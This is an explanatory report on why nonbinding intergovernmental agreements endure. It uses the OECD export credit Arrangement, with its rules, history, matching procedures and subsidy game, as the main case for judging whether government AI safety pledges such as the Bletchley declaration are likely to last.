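# Why some nonbinding agreements between governments last, and what that means for AI safety pledges

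## What a nonbinding agreement is and how to tell whether it lasts

A nonbinding agreement is a commitment between governments that creates no duty under international law, so no court will enforce it and a government can abandon it without breaking the law. Governments make such agreements on many subjects, including bank regulation, nuclear programs and data sharing between regulators. Some have lasted for decades, while others collapsed within a few years. Their legal form cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for all of them.

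The Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits is a nonbinding agreement that has held since 1978. It limits the help that industrialized countries give their exporters through export credit agencies. These government-backed bodies lend to foreign buyers of national exports or insure such loans. Without limits, they tend to outbid each other with cheap credit at their taxpayers' expense. The Arrangement has eleven members, counting the European Union as one, and is serviced by the secretariat of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. It has no procedure for signature or ratification. Yet Levit (2004), in *The Dynamics of International Trade Finance Regulation*, compared the agencies' lending programs with the rules and found consistent compliance, in a market then worth about $50 billion a year.

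By contrast, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not last. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) recount in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that the Obama administration insisted on a nonbinding text so that it would not need the approval of Congress, where majorities in both houses opposed the deal. It then lifted sanctions with waiver powers that Congress had already given the president. The next president held the same powers, and the United States left the deal in 2018.

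### Treaties, soft law and gentlemen's agreements

A nonbinding agreement has none of the legal consequences of a treaty, which the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as an agreement between states that is written and governed by international law. A state consents to be bound by a treaty, usually in two steps: its representative signs, and the state later ratifies, after obtaining any approval its constitution requires. It then has a legal duty to do what the treaty requires. If it fails, it is legally responsible, and the injured states may claim reparations or take countermeasures, which are retaliatory acts that would otherwise be unlawful. International law also restricts when and how a state may withdraw from a treaty.

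American usage can mislead because the US Constitution reserves the word "treaty" for agreements that two thirds of the senators present approve. Presidents conclude most of the country's binding agreements without that vote, as "executive agreements". Bradley (2024), in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, cites a State Department count of 702 Senate-approved treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Under international law, a binding executive agreement is also a treaty, and other states may hold the United States to it.

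The newest official definition of a nonbinding agreement comes from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), which presented the drafting committee's provisional text in June 2026, describes a written agreement between states or international organizations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee chose the words "as such" carefully, because a nonbinding text may still help a tribunal interpret a treaty, and a state may give it force at home through legislation.

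Binding and nonbinding agreements can be hard to tell apart. American and British lawyers ask what the governments intended, while others look to the text, its subject and its context. Governments sometimes disagree about the status of an agreement both have accepted. The United States regarded the Iran deal as nonbinding, while Iran regarded it as binding. In the 1990s the United States treated certain defense memoranda as binding, but its partners Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom did not. Wording offers some guidance. The State Department advises negotiators to write "should" or "intend to" rather than "shall" in a nonbinding text, but Bradley and colleagues found "shall" in 45 percent of the formal nonbinding agreements they collected, and in 31 percent of those that expressly disclaimed legal force.

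Many writers use "soft law" as another name for nonbinding agreements, though some also apply it to vague or weak provisions in treaties. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, extend it further, to the rulings of international tribunals, which do not bind states outside the dispute but influence how those states read the same rule. The narrow sense is the useful one for studying durability, since a nonbinding agreement can be as precise and demanding as any treaty. A gentlemen's agreement is a nonbinding agreement whose members say openly that it rests on their word, which is how the Participants describe the Arrangement.

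Treaties and nonbinding agreements differ less in practice than in law. States seldom take each other to court over treaties either, and compliance with both kinds of agreement depends heavily on self-interest, reciprocity and reputation. Bradley and colleagues still think that treaties create commitments that are harder to abandon. Foreign partners can see from a legislature's open debate and vote how much domestic support a promise has, and breaking a treaty probably does more harm to a government's reputation. Officials they interviewed had acted accordingly. A former State Department lawyer, for example, recalled that the United States preferred a binding text when it wanted the other country to pay attention. The interviews are evidence of what officials expect, not a comparison of compliance rates, which would be much harder to make.

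### Why governments choose the weaker form

The most obvious advantage of a nonbinding agreement is speed. An official at the US Federal Trade Commission described the State Department's review of a nonbinding text as little more than an exchange of emails, whereas a regulator in Colombia that wants a binding agreement effectively needs an act of its congress. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which affects every decision about what form an agreement should take. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told a House committee in 2015 that passing a treaty had become "physically impossible".

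Nonbinding agreements are also easier to revise, because officials can amend the text at their next meeting without sending it back to a dozen legislatures. The US Defense Department takes advantage of this by signing a binding framework on matters such as liability and then adding nonbinding annexes for particular programs. Hathaway suggests in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a set of slides for the Council of Europe, that the nonbinding form may be better suited to fields with fast-moving technology, for much the same reason.

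Agreements that are easy to leave appeal to governments that doubt they can deliver what they promise. The US Environmental Protection Agency prefers nonbinding texts because its funding for a project may disappear. Antitrust officials use them as a trial period with countries they do not yet know well, and may move to a binding agreement once trust has grown.

This flexibility makes an agreement less credible, and how much less depends on the structure of the bargain. If both sides perform a little at a time, as when two regulators exchange information every month, either can stop as soon as the other does, and the threat of stopping largely replaces a legal remedy. If one side must hand over a large sum before the other begins, it has good reason to want a treaty. Export credit is closer to the first, safer case, because agencies compete for contracts year after year and a government that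 undercuts its rivals today will meet them again on the next sale.

A good compliance record is harder to interpret because governments' reasons for choosing a nonbinding agreement also affect whether they comply. Governments often choose this form when their interests already converge and they need only settle the details, which raises the compliance rate. They also choose it when they are unsure they can keep the promise, and those cases lower the rate. Both effects are separate from any influence of the nonbinding form itself.

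Governments now routinely choose nonbinding agreements. Bradley and colleagues built the first large databases of American practice by searching public archives, filing information requests with more than twenty agencies and suing three departments that were slow to answer. They gathered more than 800 joint statements, which are issued after high-level meetings, and more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements, many of which have numbered articles and termination clauses like a treaty. By 2016, where their comparison ends, the nonbinding agreements they had found were beginning to outnumber the binding ones. The number of treaties presidents sent to the Senate fell from about 23 a year under Bill Clinton to about five under Barack Obama. Older records are less complete, which exaggerates the growth in nonbinding agreements, but nearly every official they interviewed and most of the foreign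 experts they surveyed reported the same trend. One respondent estimated that 70 percent of the agreements Mexico's foreign ministry reviews are now nonbinding, while the Dutch respondent had seen no increase.

These figures count the agreements governments made, and nobody knows how many they kept. Only since September 2023 has the US executive had to report nonbinding agreements with a significant foreign policy impact to Congress and publish them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since urged the State Department to adopt written procedures for meeting the 120-day publication deadline. The law exempts agreements that rest on military or intelligence authorities, as Bradley points out, although the Defense Department accounts for more of the formal agreements in the databases than any other agency. Without a survival rate for all nonbinding agreements, researchers have to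 compare cases, and the well-known cases are not a random sample.

### Four measures of durability

Calling an agreement durable can mean any of four things. Survival on paper means the text remains in force and the members still meet. Compliance means the members' conduct fits the rules. Effect is the difference between what the governments do and what they would have done without the rules. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity worldwide that the rules still apply to.

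An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that four coastal states agree to catch no more than 100,000 tons of herring a year between them. Their fleets catch 90,000 tons, the most their ports can handle, and boats from other countries catch another 10,000. Twenty years later the agreement is still in force, the ministers meet every spring, and the four fleets have never exceeded the limit. The agreement has survived with perfect compliance, but it has had no effect, because the fleets would have caught 90,000 tons without it. Meanwhile, boats from other countries have raised their catch to 210,000 tons, reducing the four states' share of the total from 90 percent to 30 percent and putting the herring in danger.

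Survival is the easiest of the four to observe and the least informative. *Cascading Noncompliance*, by Bunte, Gertz and Zeitz, treats the breakdown of cooperation as a spectrum. At one end, a government renounces an institution, as Ecuador did in 2009 when it left an international center for arbitrating investment disputes. Further along, members stay but break particular rules, until so many are doing so that cooperation has effectively ended even though the institution still exists. Informal arrangements are especially likely to fade this way because they usually have no tribunal to declare a breach, and outsiders may not notice for years.

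Compliance is less objective than it looks because it depends on what counts as a breach. Levit praises the Arrangement for procedures that redefine compliance to fit what the agencies actually do, so an agency that departs from the standard terms by the permitted route is still complying. Bunte and colleagues apply a stricter test to informal agreements and count conduct against the members' shared purpose as noncompliance, even if it breaks no formal obligation. The same cheap loan could therefore pass the first test and fail the second. Neither test is wrong, but a compliance rate means little unless we know which test was used, because a flexible agreement will always do better on the first.

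To judge whether an agreement had an effect, a researcher has to estimate what governments would have done without it. The researcher can compare members with similar nonmembers, compare conduct before and after a rule changed, or look for times when a government gave up something it plainly wanted. Each method leaves room for doubt. The last is often the most persuasive in a single case, since a government that refuses a profitable deal because of a rule has shown that the rule made it give something up.

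Coverage can decline even when every member complies. Bunte and colleagues observe that China has become a major export lender since the mid-2000s but remains outside the Arrangement and is free to undercut its terms. Levit's tables stop in 2003, before most of that growth, so the strongest evidence of compliance comes from a time when the Participants faced much less outside competition.

### The AI pledges and four explanations

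The AI safety pledges in this report are nonbinding commitments by governments on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The main ones are the declarations from the international summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris, along with understandings between individual governments, notably the United States and China. Promises that AI companies made at the same summits are separate, because they don't commit any government. The Bletchley declaration is three years old, and the Iran deal was about that old when the United States left it, so the declaration's survival so far is weak evidence that it will last. A treaty may not replace such pledges soon. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the American shift toward nonbinding agreements among the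 trends that should temper such proposals.

Whether the export credit Arrangement is a useful guide for AI safety pledges depends on why it lasted. One explanation is that every Participant saves money when all of them restrain their subsidies, so each complies out of self-interest. If that is the only reason, compliance should weaken once the savings shrink, however well drafted the rules are, and governments without a similar shared interest in AI would gain little by copying the Arrangement's text.

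Another explanation is that the Arrangement has lasted because of its procedures. The Participants notify each other of unusual offers and may respond to a rival's easier terms by easing their own, so they have much less to gain from cheating and much less fear of being cheated. Levit, who had worked as a lawyer at the American export credit agency, accepts that interests matter but concludes that the Arrangement's design matters most. Other governments could also copy the procedures more easily than any other part of the Arrangement's record.

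Peer scrutiny may also help a nonbinding agreement last. Officials who must regularly explain their government's conduct to the same foreign colleagues have a reason to avoid embarrassment, even when no penalty follows. The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of the information shared at such meetings, because a government may change course after a review simply because it learned what others do.

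The remaining explanation is that the promise was incorporated into binding law. Legislatures and regulators can write nonbinding rules into domestic law, as many have done with the Basel Accords on banking, and treaties can refer to them. Officials are then following law that a court will enforce. To the extent that this happened with export credits, the Arrangement's long life is partly due to binding law, and AI pledges without such legal ties should not be expected to last as long.

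## How the export credit Arrangement works

The Arrangement limits the terms of export credits. With a few exceptions, such as coal-fired power plants, the Participants do not restrict what an agency may support or how much, and they leave price and quality to the exporters. The rules cover loans that the buyer repays over two years or more, but not sales of weapons or farm commodities.

### A gas turbine for Brazil

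Levit illustrates the rules with an invented sale. General Electric wants to sell a $10 million gas turbine to a power project in Brazil, in competition with Siemens of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan. The buyer compares the machines on price, reliability and efficiency. It also asks each bidder for a financing offer, because it would rather not pay in full up front. General Electric could lend the money itself, but that would tie up its capital. It could look for a commercial bank, but the bank might charge a lot for the risk of lending to a Brazilian project, or refuse. Otherwise it can turn to the Export-Import Bank of the United States (Ex-Im Bank), the American export credit agency, which would probably guarantee a commercial bank's loan to the buyer. If the buyer defaulted, Ex-Im Bank would repay the lender and try to recover the money, and American taxpayers might bear the loss.

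In Levit's example, under the 2003 rules, the buyer pays 15 percent of the price, or $1.5 million, by the time it takes possession of the turbine. It repays the other $8.5 million over at most ten years, in equal installments every six months. If Ex-Im Bank lends directly, it must charge at least 4.75 percent interest. It also charges a premium for the risk of default, which Levit puts at 14.78 percent of the loan, or about $1.26 million. The premium on a five-year loan would be only 8 percent, because less can go wrong in that time. The German and Japanese agencies would offer similar terms, with interest rates tied to their own markets, so the buyer could choose the best turbine for the money.

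Without these limits, an agency could help its exporter win the sale by easing any of the four terms. The softer offers below are hypothetical, and the buyer's gains are derived from Levit's figures.

| Term | Offer within the 2003 rules | Softer offer | Gain to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down payment | 15 percent | None | $1.5 million less cash at the start |
| Interest on a direct loan | 4.75 percent | 2.75 percent | About $890,000 less interest over ten years |
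| Repayment term | 10 years | 15 years | Principal payments of $567,000 a year instead of $850,000 |
| Risk premium | 14.78 percent | 7.39 percent | About $630,000 less in fees |

The interest cut alone is worth almost 9 percent of the turbine's price, so a manufacturer with a more expensive machine could win the contract unless the other agencies cut their rates as well.

The Participants need a limit on each term because an agency that cannot loosen one can loosen another. The interest floor, for example, applies only when a government lends money itself or subsidizes the rate. When it guarantees a commercial loan, the bank sets the interest rate, and the government can most easily hide a subsidy by charging too low a premium for the guarantee.

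The current version of the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) took effect in January 2026. The buyer must still pay at least 15 percent up front, and official support may not exceed 85 percent of the contract value. An agency may also finance some of the buyer's spending in the buyer's own country, up to half the contract value in a country like Brazil. The longest repayment term is now 15 years for most goods and 12 years for a conventional power plant. The 12-year limit is older than Levit's example suggests. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 22 December 2000* (2004), which reproduces the earlier rules, also allowed 12 years for power plant equipment if the agency gave notice. Aircraft, ships, nuclear plants and climate projects have different limits, set out in their own annexes.

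### How the rules tightened, 1973 to 1997

Before the 1970s, the industrialized countries subsidized their exporters in such different ways that they had little basis for a bargain. The United States offered long repayment terms but disapproved of subsidized interest. Several European agencies could not easily raise long-term money, so they offered shorter loans at below-market rates. The oil shock of 1973 pushed most industrialized countries into trade deficits. Governments wanted more exports to pay for oil, just as rising interest rates made subsidizing loans more expensive. Long-term lending by the agencies, including guarantees and insurance, grew almost fivefold between 1972 and 1982.

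Finance ministers began discussing limits on export credit in the hallways of a World Bank and International Monetary Fund meeting in 1973. These discussions led to the "Consensus" in 1976. In form, it was a set of parallel undertakings by individual governments, not a joint agreement. A larger group of governments agreed on the Arrangement in February 1978, and it took effect that April.

The OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) lists the founding Participants as the European Economic Community, then nine members, and eleven other countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, Greece, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Austria and New Zealand joined later that year. Six of these countries have since entered the European Union (EU) and no longer take part separately. Korea joined in 1997 and Türkiye in 2018, and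 the United Kingdom returned as a separate Participant in 2021, after leaving the EU. The eleven current Participants are Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. A country can join only if the existing Participants invite it, but it need not belong to the OECD.

The Participants started with interest rates and took sixteen years to remove most of the subsidy. In 1978 they set a floor of 7.5 to 8 percent regardless of each country's market rates, which favored countries where borrowing was expensive. American long-term rates reached 14 percent in 1980, so a dollar loan at 8 percent could follow the rules and still be far below the market rate. In a country where the market rate was 6 percent, the agency had to charge more than a commercial bank.

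In 1983 the Participants raised the floor to between 10 and 12 percent and introduced market-based minimums for currencies with low interest rates. The OECD dates the first Commercial Interest Reference Rates to that year. Levit calls the 1983 mechanism rudimentary and dates the full formula to 1987. Under this formula, the lowest permitted rate is the yield on a government bond in the same currency plus a margin, normally one percentage point. The 4.75 percent in the turbine example was the dollar rate for loans longer than eight and a half years in November 2003, so the matching Treasury yield was 3.75 percent.

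Because the agencies recalculate these rates every month, the Participants do not have to renegotiate whenever markets move. In 1991 they extended the formula to loans in all their currencies, except loans to the poorest countries, and they ended that exception in the Schaerer package of 1994. The one-point margin remains in place. In January 2026, the Participants removed a deadline for its use, according to the OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings*.

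Stricter rules on loans made foreign aid a more attractive way to subsidize a sale. Tied aid is aid that the recipient must spend on the donor's exports. A government that could not offer Brazil a cheap export loan might offer an interest-free loan for the same turbine and call it aid. The Participants responded by requiring tied aid to be generous. They measure its generosity by the share of the loan that is effectively a gift:

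gift share = 1 − (present value of the repayments ÷ amount lent)

Suppose a government lends $1 million without interest, and the borrower repays it in one sum after twenty years. At a discount rate of 5.9 percent, the repayment is worth about $318,000 today, so the gift share is 68 percent. A high minimum share discourages governments from using aid to win contracts, because a government that offers aid must give away a large part of the money and can't just add a small gift to an ordinary loan.

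The Participants raised the minimum gift share for tied aid from 20 to 25 percent in 1985 and to 35 percent in the Wallén package of 1987. That package also replaced a flat 10 percent discount rate with rates closer to the market for each currency. The flat rate had exaggerated the gift in currencies with low interest rates, where a loan at 6 percent looked generous even if 6 percent was the market rate. In December 1991 the Helsinki package prohibited tied aid to richer developing countries and to projects that could pay for themselves commercially, although very generous aid remained exempt. The minimum is now 50 percent for the least developed countries and 35 percent for others that qualify. Brazil's income per person is too high for it to qualify, so tied aid could fund its turbine only if the gift share were at least 80 percent.

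Risk premiums were the last major gap in the Arrangement. An agency that charges 5 percent to cover a risk worth 15 percent subsidizes the buyer, even if the interest rate is correct. The Participants asked a group of technical experts for a proposal and in 1997 adopted the Knaepen package, which sorts countries by how likely they are to repay their foreign debts and sets a minimum premium for each group. A statistical model produces a first classification, and officials may adjust it for political risks the model leaves out. The minimum also depends on the length of the loan and on how much of the loss the agency would cover. The agencies had until April 1999 to change their fees and train their staff. Korea, which had just joined, could start at 40 percent of the minimum and reach the full amount by 2002.

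*State of Play in the OECD*, Ex-Im Bank's review of developments in 2003, describes a pattern in these negotiations. The Participants first exchange information about a practice. They then agree on rules and a measure of progress, make the standard stricter over time, and finally refine it as conditions change. By 2003, interest rates had gone through the whole sequence, but "market windows" had not begun it. These are lenders, or parts of lenders, that say they operate commercially while benefiting from government support. Germany and Canada, which had the largest market windows, would not agree to share information about them. Every rule needs consensus, so the Participants could not act without the two countries' consent. For the same reason, the Arrangement has grown only where no member was determined to resist.

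### Breaking a rule with notice, until 2003

The Participants never created a court or a formal penalty, but until the end of 2003 they had an unusual procedure for breaking the rules. The text at the time contained both an undertaking not to "derogate" (offer easier terms than the rules allowed) and instructions for a government that decided to do so anyway.

Suppose the German agency wanted to give the Brazilian buyer fourteen years to repay, two more than even the special limit for power plants allowed. It had to notify all the other Participants at least ten days before committing itself, but it did not have to justify the decision. During those ten days any other Participant could ask for a discussion, which lengthened the wait. The others could object and try to dissuade the German agency, but they could not veto the offer. Once the waiting period was over, the agency could make it.

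The other agencies could then match it. If Ex-Im Bank also offered fourteen years, it made an identical match and only had to tell the others promptly. It could instead keep the shorter term and cut its interest rate below the floor. This non-identical match broke a different rule from the one the Germans had broken, so Ex-Im Bank had to give advance notice, and the other Participants could match its offer in turn. The same sequence applied to tied aid, with thirty days' notice instead of ten.

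Levit counts an agency that followed these steps as complying, even though its loan exceeded the limits. The Participants insisted on notice but only strongly expected agencies to stay within the limits. Notice mattered because easier terms win a contract only if competitors learn of them too late to respond. With ten days' warning, competitors could have an equal offer ready before the buyer decided, and the first agency would have given up money without gaining an advantage.

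In the text that took effect on 1 January 2004, the Participants removed the derogation procedure, which had let them depart from the export credit rules after giving notice. Ex-Im Bank explains that they did so because World Trade Organization panels had ruled that a loan could follow the Arrangement's matching rules and still be an illegal subsidy. Levit's article, which praises the procedure, appeared the same year. The Arrangement has operated without the procedure for almost 23 of its 48 years. The procedure therefore cannot explain why the Arrangement has survived since 2004, although matching, which the Participants kept, still might.

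### What happens to an easier offer now

If the German agency offered fourteen years for the turbine today, it would break the rules. Another Participant with reasonable grounds for suspicion would inform the OECD secretariat, which would immediately pass the information on. The German agency would have two working days to clarify its offer. Any Participant could then ask for a special meeting, which the secretariat would have to arrange within five working days. The disputed terms could not take effect until that meeting reached an outcome.

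The article on these consultations provides for no further steps, such as a vote, a ruling or a penalty. According to Ex-Im Bank, the Arrangement is enforced through openness, pressure from the other members and the expectation that a violation would bring a high-level political response or a matching offer. World Trade Organization and EU law, which are separate from the Arrangement, provide legal remedies for some violations.

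A Participant may match easier terms offered by another Participant or by a country outside the group. It must first make every reasonable effort to confirm that a government is supporting the competing offer, since buyers have an interest in exaggerating what others have promised. It must then notify the other Participants and observe the same waiting period that would have applied to the original offer. If that wait would run past the bid deadline, it need only announce its intention to match as early as possible. Matched terms count as complying with the main financial rules, but Participants must also take their other international obligations into account. The main articles no longer contain a separate procedure for non-identical matches.

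Agencies still give advance notice, but now mainly of loans that the rules allow and that other Participants may want to examine. An agency must notify them ten calendar days before it commits to a loan of more than 10 million special drawing rights for longer than ten years. Special drawing rights are the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, each worth somewhat more than a dollar. A twelve-year loan of $51 million for six turbines would therefore need notice, but one of $8.5 million for a single turbine would not. Agencies must also give ten days' notice of certain large loans with unusual repayment schedules or low premiums. In a few cases, such as when the premium is based on a guarantor in a safer country, any Participant may request a discussion, and the agency must then wait another ten days.

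Agencies now report some of this information only after the fact. In 2017 the Participants set a general threshold for advance notice of 2 million special drawing rights, and the main threshold is now five times as high. But agencies must report the actual repayment term and schedule of every loan they support, including those that needed no advance notice. These reports can reveal a pattern of generous lending, but they come too late for a competitor to match a particular offer.

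The Participants have kept a version of the old procedure for tied aid. A government that plans to offer such aid must usually give notice at least thirty working days before bids close or before it commits itself, whichever comes first. If other Participants doubt that the project qualifies, they can request consultations and ask for evidence, including a feasibility study. A government that fails to win substantial support should reconsider, but it can still proceed. To do so, it must notify the others again and write to the OECD's secretary-general to explain what overriding non-trade national interest requires the aid. It must then wait at least ten more working days before committing the money. The Participants say they expect such cases to be "unusual and infrequent".

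### Changing the terms together

If all the Participants agree, they can adopt a common line, which sets easier or stricter terms than usual for one deal or one kind of deal. For example, if the Brazilian project could not repay within twelve years, the American government could propose letting every agency offer fourteen. No bidder would then gain an advantage from the longer term.

The proposal goes only to the secretariat, which sends it to the other Participants. It lists the buyer, the project, the known competitors, the proposed terms and the reasons for the request. The register of common lines does not show which government made the proposal, although the secretariat may tell a Participant that asks. This partial anonymity probably makes it easier to propose a common line without drawing attention to a particular exporter's bid.

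The Participants have twenty calendar days to accept or reject a proposed common line, ask for more information or suggest an alternative. If a government replies that it has no position because no exporter has approached it, it counts as accepting. If nobody has rejected the proposal after twenty days but some governments have not answered, the secretariat gives them another eight days, after which any government that still has not answered also counts as accepting. The common line takes effect three days after the secretariat announces the result, so a proposal that some members never answer can become a rule in about a month.

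A single explicit rejection stops the proposal, although a government may reject one element and accept the others. A government can also make its acceptance conditional on another government's explicit acceptance, which prevents a direct competitor from hiding its intentions by staying silent. The rule on silence preserves every member's veto but requires a government to use it openly and on time. Officials with no exporter in the competition can ignore the message without blocking everyone else.

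A common line normally lasts two years. If it concerns a specific sale, a Participant can get another two years by asking within fourteen days of the original expiry date. Levit reports that under the 2003 rules a government could abandon a common line after giving sixty days' notice, and the others could then match its new terms. The present articles on common lines contain no such provision. Since 2004, then, a government that wants easier terms for an ordinary export loan has needed every other Participant to agree, or at least not to object, unless it is matching an offer already made by someone else.

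### Questions, reviews and withdrawal

Much of the contact between agencies happens before anyone makes an offer. An agency that has received an application for support may ask another what terms it is considering, but it must first state the most generous terms it would support. The other agency has seven calendar days to reply with the best indication it can give of its likely decision. If its plans change, it must correct its answer without delay. A Participant can also request a face-to-face meeting, and the other government must agree within ten working days.

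These exchanges protect the agencies from a buyer who tells each of them that a competitor has offered more. They also create a risk for exporters, who give their agencies confidential details of prices and customers, so communications between the agencies' designated contacts are confidential. Since 2004, countries outside the group have been able to see standard notifications and ask about a sale they are competing for, if they answer similar questions themselves.

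The earlier Council of the European Union text required the Participants to review the Arrangement at least once a year. The current text requires them to do so "regularly" and sets separate timetables for particular rules. For instance, they must reassess country risk classifications at least annually and review the interest rate rules by July 2027. The secretariat reports every two years on how the agencies use the flexible repayment options. If more than 30 percent of the loans depend on these options, the Participants must review the rules governing them. This requirement addresses a danger noted in the earlier text, that agencies might come to regard the most generous permitted terms as normal.

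A Participant can leave by notifying the secretariat in writing, and an email is enough. It does not have to give a reason. The withdrawal takes effect after 180 days, up from 60 under the earlier rules. During that time, the other Participants can adjust their own lending or try to persuade the departing Participant to stay. The OECD's account of membership changes includes countries that gave up their separate places when they joined the EU, but none that left to escape the rules.

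## Did shared interest or procedure keep members compliant?

One explanation for members' compliance with the Arrangement is that it saves their governments money. When rival governments all subsidized export loans in the 1970s, the subsidies largely cancelled out, so exporters won roughly the same contracts they would have won without them, while taxpayers paid for the cheaper loans.

Moravcsik makes the best case for an explanation based on interests in *Disciplining trade finance* (1989), though he doesn't rely on savings alone. He divides cooperation into stages and explains each one differently. In his account, a government's aims for an agreement depend on which of its ministries and agencies control export credit, and how far it achieves them depends on its power over the other governments. Compliance then depends on what the members can find out about each other.

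The governments save at the expense of two groups. In 1986 Daniel Kohler and Peter Reuter of the RAND research institute described the Arrangement as a cartel. Moravcsik adds that it is directed against developing countries, which buy the goods, and the members' own exporters. He cites a World Bank study that found exporting firms and importing countries benefit equally from subsidized credit. Both therefore have reason to press an agency for easier terms. Each member of a cartel can also profit by undercutting the rest, so governments may all want an agreement and still be tempted to break it.

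### Levit's subsidy game

Levit illustrates this temptation with a simple game. Two countries compete for a contract worth $1,000. If neither or both subsidize the loan, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one subsidizes, its chance rises to 75 percent. A subsidy costs $100. Each country's expected loss is its chance of losing the contract multiplied by $1,000, plus the cost of any subsidy. A country that subsidizes alone has an expected loss of $350, which is $250 from the 25 percent chance of losing the contract plus $100 for the subsidy.

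| | Loss if a subsidy costs $100 | Loss if a subsidy costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country subsidizes | $500 each | $500 each |
| One country subsidizes alone | $350 | $450 |
| Its rival, which does not subsidize | $750 | $750 |
| Both countries subsidize | $600 each | $700 each |

Each country is better off subsidizing, whatever the other does. A subsidy reduces its loss from $500 to $350 if the rival abstains, and from $750 to $600 if the rival subsidizes. Both countries therefore subsidize and lose $600 each, although each would lose only $500 if they could trust each other to abstain. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

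The last column represents the period after the 1973 oil shock, when subsidies cost more. Subsidizing is still each country's best choice, but mutual subsidies now waste $200 per country instead of $100. The rising waste gave finance ministers a reason to start talking.

Levit's game covers a single contract, but real agencies compete year after year. The thresholds below are calculated from Levit's figures by extending the game to repeated contracts. Suppose both countries abstain from subsidies until one cheats, after which both subsidize every contract. Cheating cuts the first country's loss on the current contract from $500 to $350, saving it $150. Its loss on every later contract then rises from $500 to $600, costing it $100 each time.

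Whether cheating pays depends on the weight, *w*, that a government gives to the next contract compared with the present one. If *w* is 0.5, a dollar lost on the next contract counts as 50 cents today, a dollar lost on the one after that as 25 cents, and so on. The weight is low if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next contract. Restraint is the better choice when

150 ≤ 100 × *w* ÷ (1 − *w*), or *w* ≥ 150 ÷ 250 = 0.6.

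With the higher subsidy cost, cheating saves only $50 at first and costs $200 on each later contract, so the threshold falls to 50 ÷ 250, or 0.2. If a subsidy costs $50, the threshold rises to 0.8. A government with a weight of 0.5 would therefore cheat when subsidies are cheap and keep its word when they are expensive.

These numbers depend on Levit's assumptions about how much a subsidy helps, and on the assumption that one breach ends cooperation forever. The Participants never punished each other that severely, and milder punishment would raise the thresholds. But the direction of the result matters more than the exact figures. If members complied only to save money, compliance should have been weakest when subsidies were cheap.

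### How matching changes the calculation

Matching deters cheating even when an agency cares little about the next contract. If the rival agency learns of an easier offer and matches it before the buyer decides, the cheating agency loses $600 instead of $350. That is $100 more than it would have lost by following the rules.

The risk that a rival will find out and match the subsidy in time can deter cheating even when detection isn't certain. Under the same assumptions, cheating on a single $1,000 contract is no longer profitable once the chance of a timely match exceeds 60 percent. A smaller chance also helps if the agencies expect to meet again. If a breach still ends cooperation, a 50 percent chance of a match reduces the weight a government must place on the next contract for compliance to be worthwhile from 0.6 to 0.2. Doubling the cost of the subsidy has the same effect, so good information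 about rivals can make up for smaller savings.

This helps explain why Moravcsik gives information such a large role. He cites a telex of 7 February 1978 from the American embassy in London about an attempt by the Korean government, then outside the group, to play the United States and Britain against each other by giving them selective information. If an agency believes a false report that a rival has offered a subsidy, it grants one in response, and the rival may then match it. Both treasuries lose, and the buyer gets a cheaper loan. An agency can avoid this by checking the report with its rival, so exchanging information benefits even a government that never intends to cheat.

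Matching has a weakness, however, because the agency that matches must pay for its own subsidy. In the basic game, matching is still worthwhile because a country loses $600 if it matches and $750 if it lets its rival subsidize alone. Levit also works through a version in which a subsidy costs the United States $100 and Britain $300, to reflect the jump in British interest rates. Britain would then lose $800 by matching an American subsidy and only $750 by ignoring it. Its threat to match would not be credible, so the United States could subsidize without expecting Britain to follow.

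A legislature can make the threat to match more credible by authorizing the money or the terms in advance. The US Congress requires Ex-Im Bank to be fully competitive with the government-supported terms that rival exporters receive. In 2002 it also authorized the bank to match loans from foreign market windows when their terms were easier than the Arrangement allowed, if doing so would advance negotiations on bringing those lenders under the rules. Such a law is meant to deter rivals from offering easier terms by convincing them that the bank would match, since frequent matching would restart the subsidy race.

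The arithmetic shows how matching could deter an agency, but Levit does not count how often agencies departed from the rules or matched each other. Deterrence is also hard to observe, because an agency that expects a match may never make the offer. The case for matching therefore rests mainly on the incentives it creates and on the Participants' decision to keep it when they abolished the derogation procedure.

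### American pressure on the holdouts

In Levit's game, every government wants to save money, but the governments that negotiated the Arrangement did not all want the same thing. By 1978, European Community members were making the crucial decisions. According to Moravcsik, France, Italy and Belgium were on one side, and West Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and usually Britain were on the other. Japan would probably accept whatever the Americans and Europeans agreed. The European dispute, which Moravcsik describes as a "game within a game", was therefore where the American negotiators concentrated their efforts.

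Moravcsik traces these preferences to the way each government organized export credit. In France, an interministerial body approved the guarantees, and its dominant members were the agencies that promoted exports and spent the money. The treasury and the insurer, which bore the costs, had less influence. The officials who decide whether to continue a subsidy race may therefore bear little of what it costs their country. Moravcsik finds the same pattern in the Arrangement's exclusions. Credits for farm and military exports, which departments of agriculture and defense administer, remained outside the rules.

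New York's deep capital market let the United States lend for longer than several European competitors could afford to. A US Treasury policy review of March 1979 set out a strategy of threatening the Europeans with long-term credits. If they would not give up low interest rates, American exporters would offer repayment periods that European agencies could not easily match. The Participants raised the minimum rates in November 1981 and again in June 1982, then agreed on the broader reform of 1983.

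A similar threat came before the tied aid reform of 1987. The Reagan administration asked Congress for a $300 million "war chest" to counter foreign offers that mixed aid with export credit, partly to put pressure on France. Moravcsik also reports a less strategic motive, which was to head off demands in Congress for a $1 billion fund. A few months earlier, the head of Ex-Im Bank had testified against any war chest.

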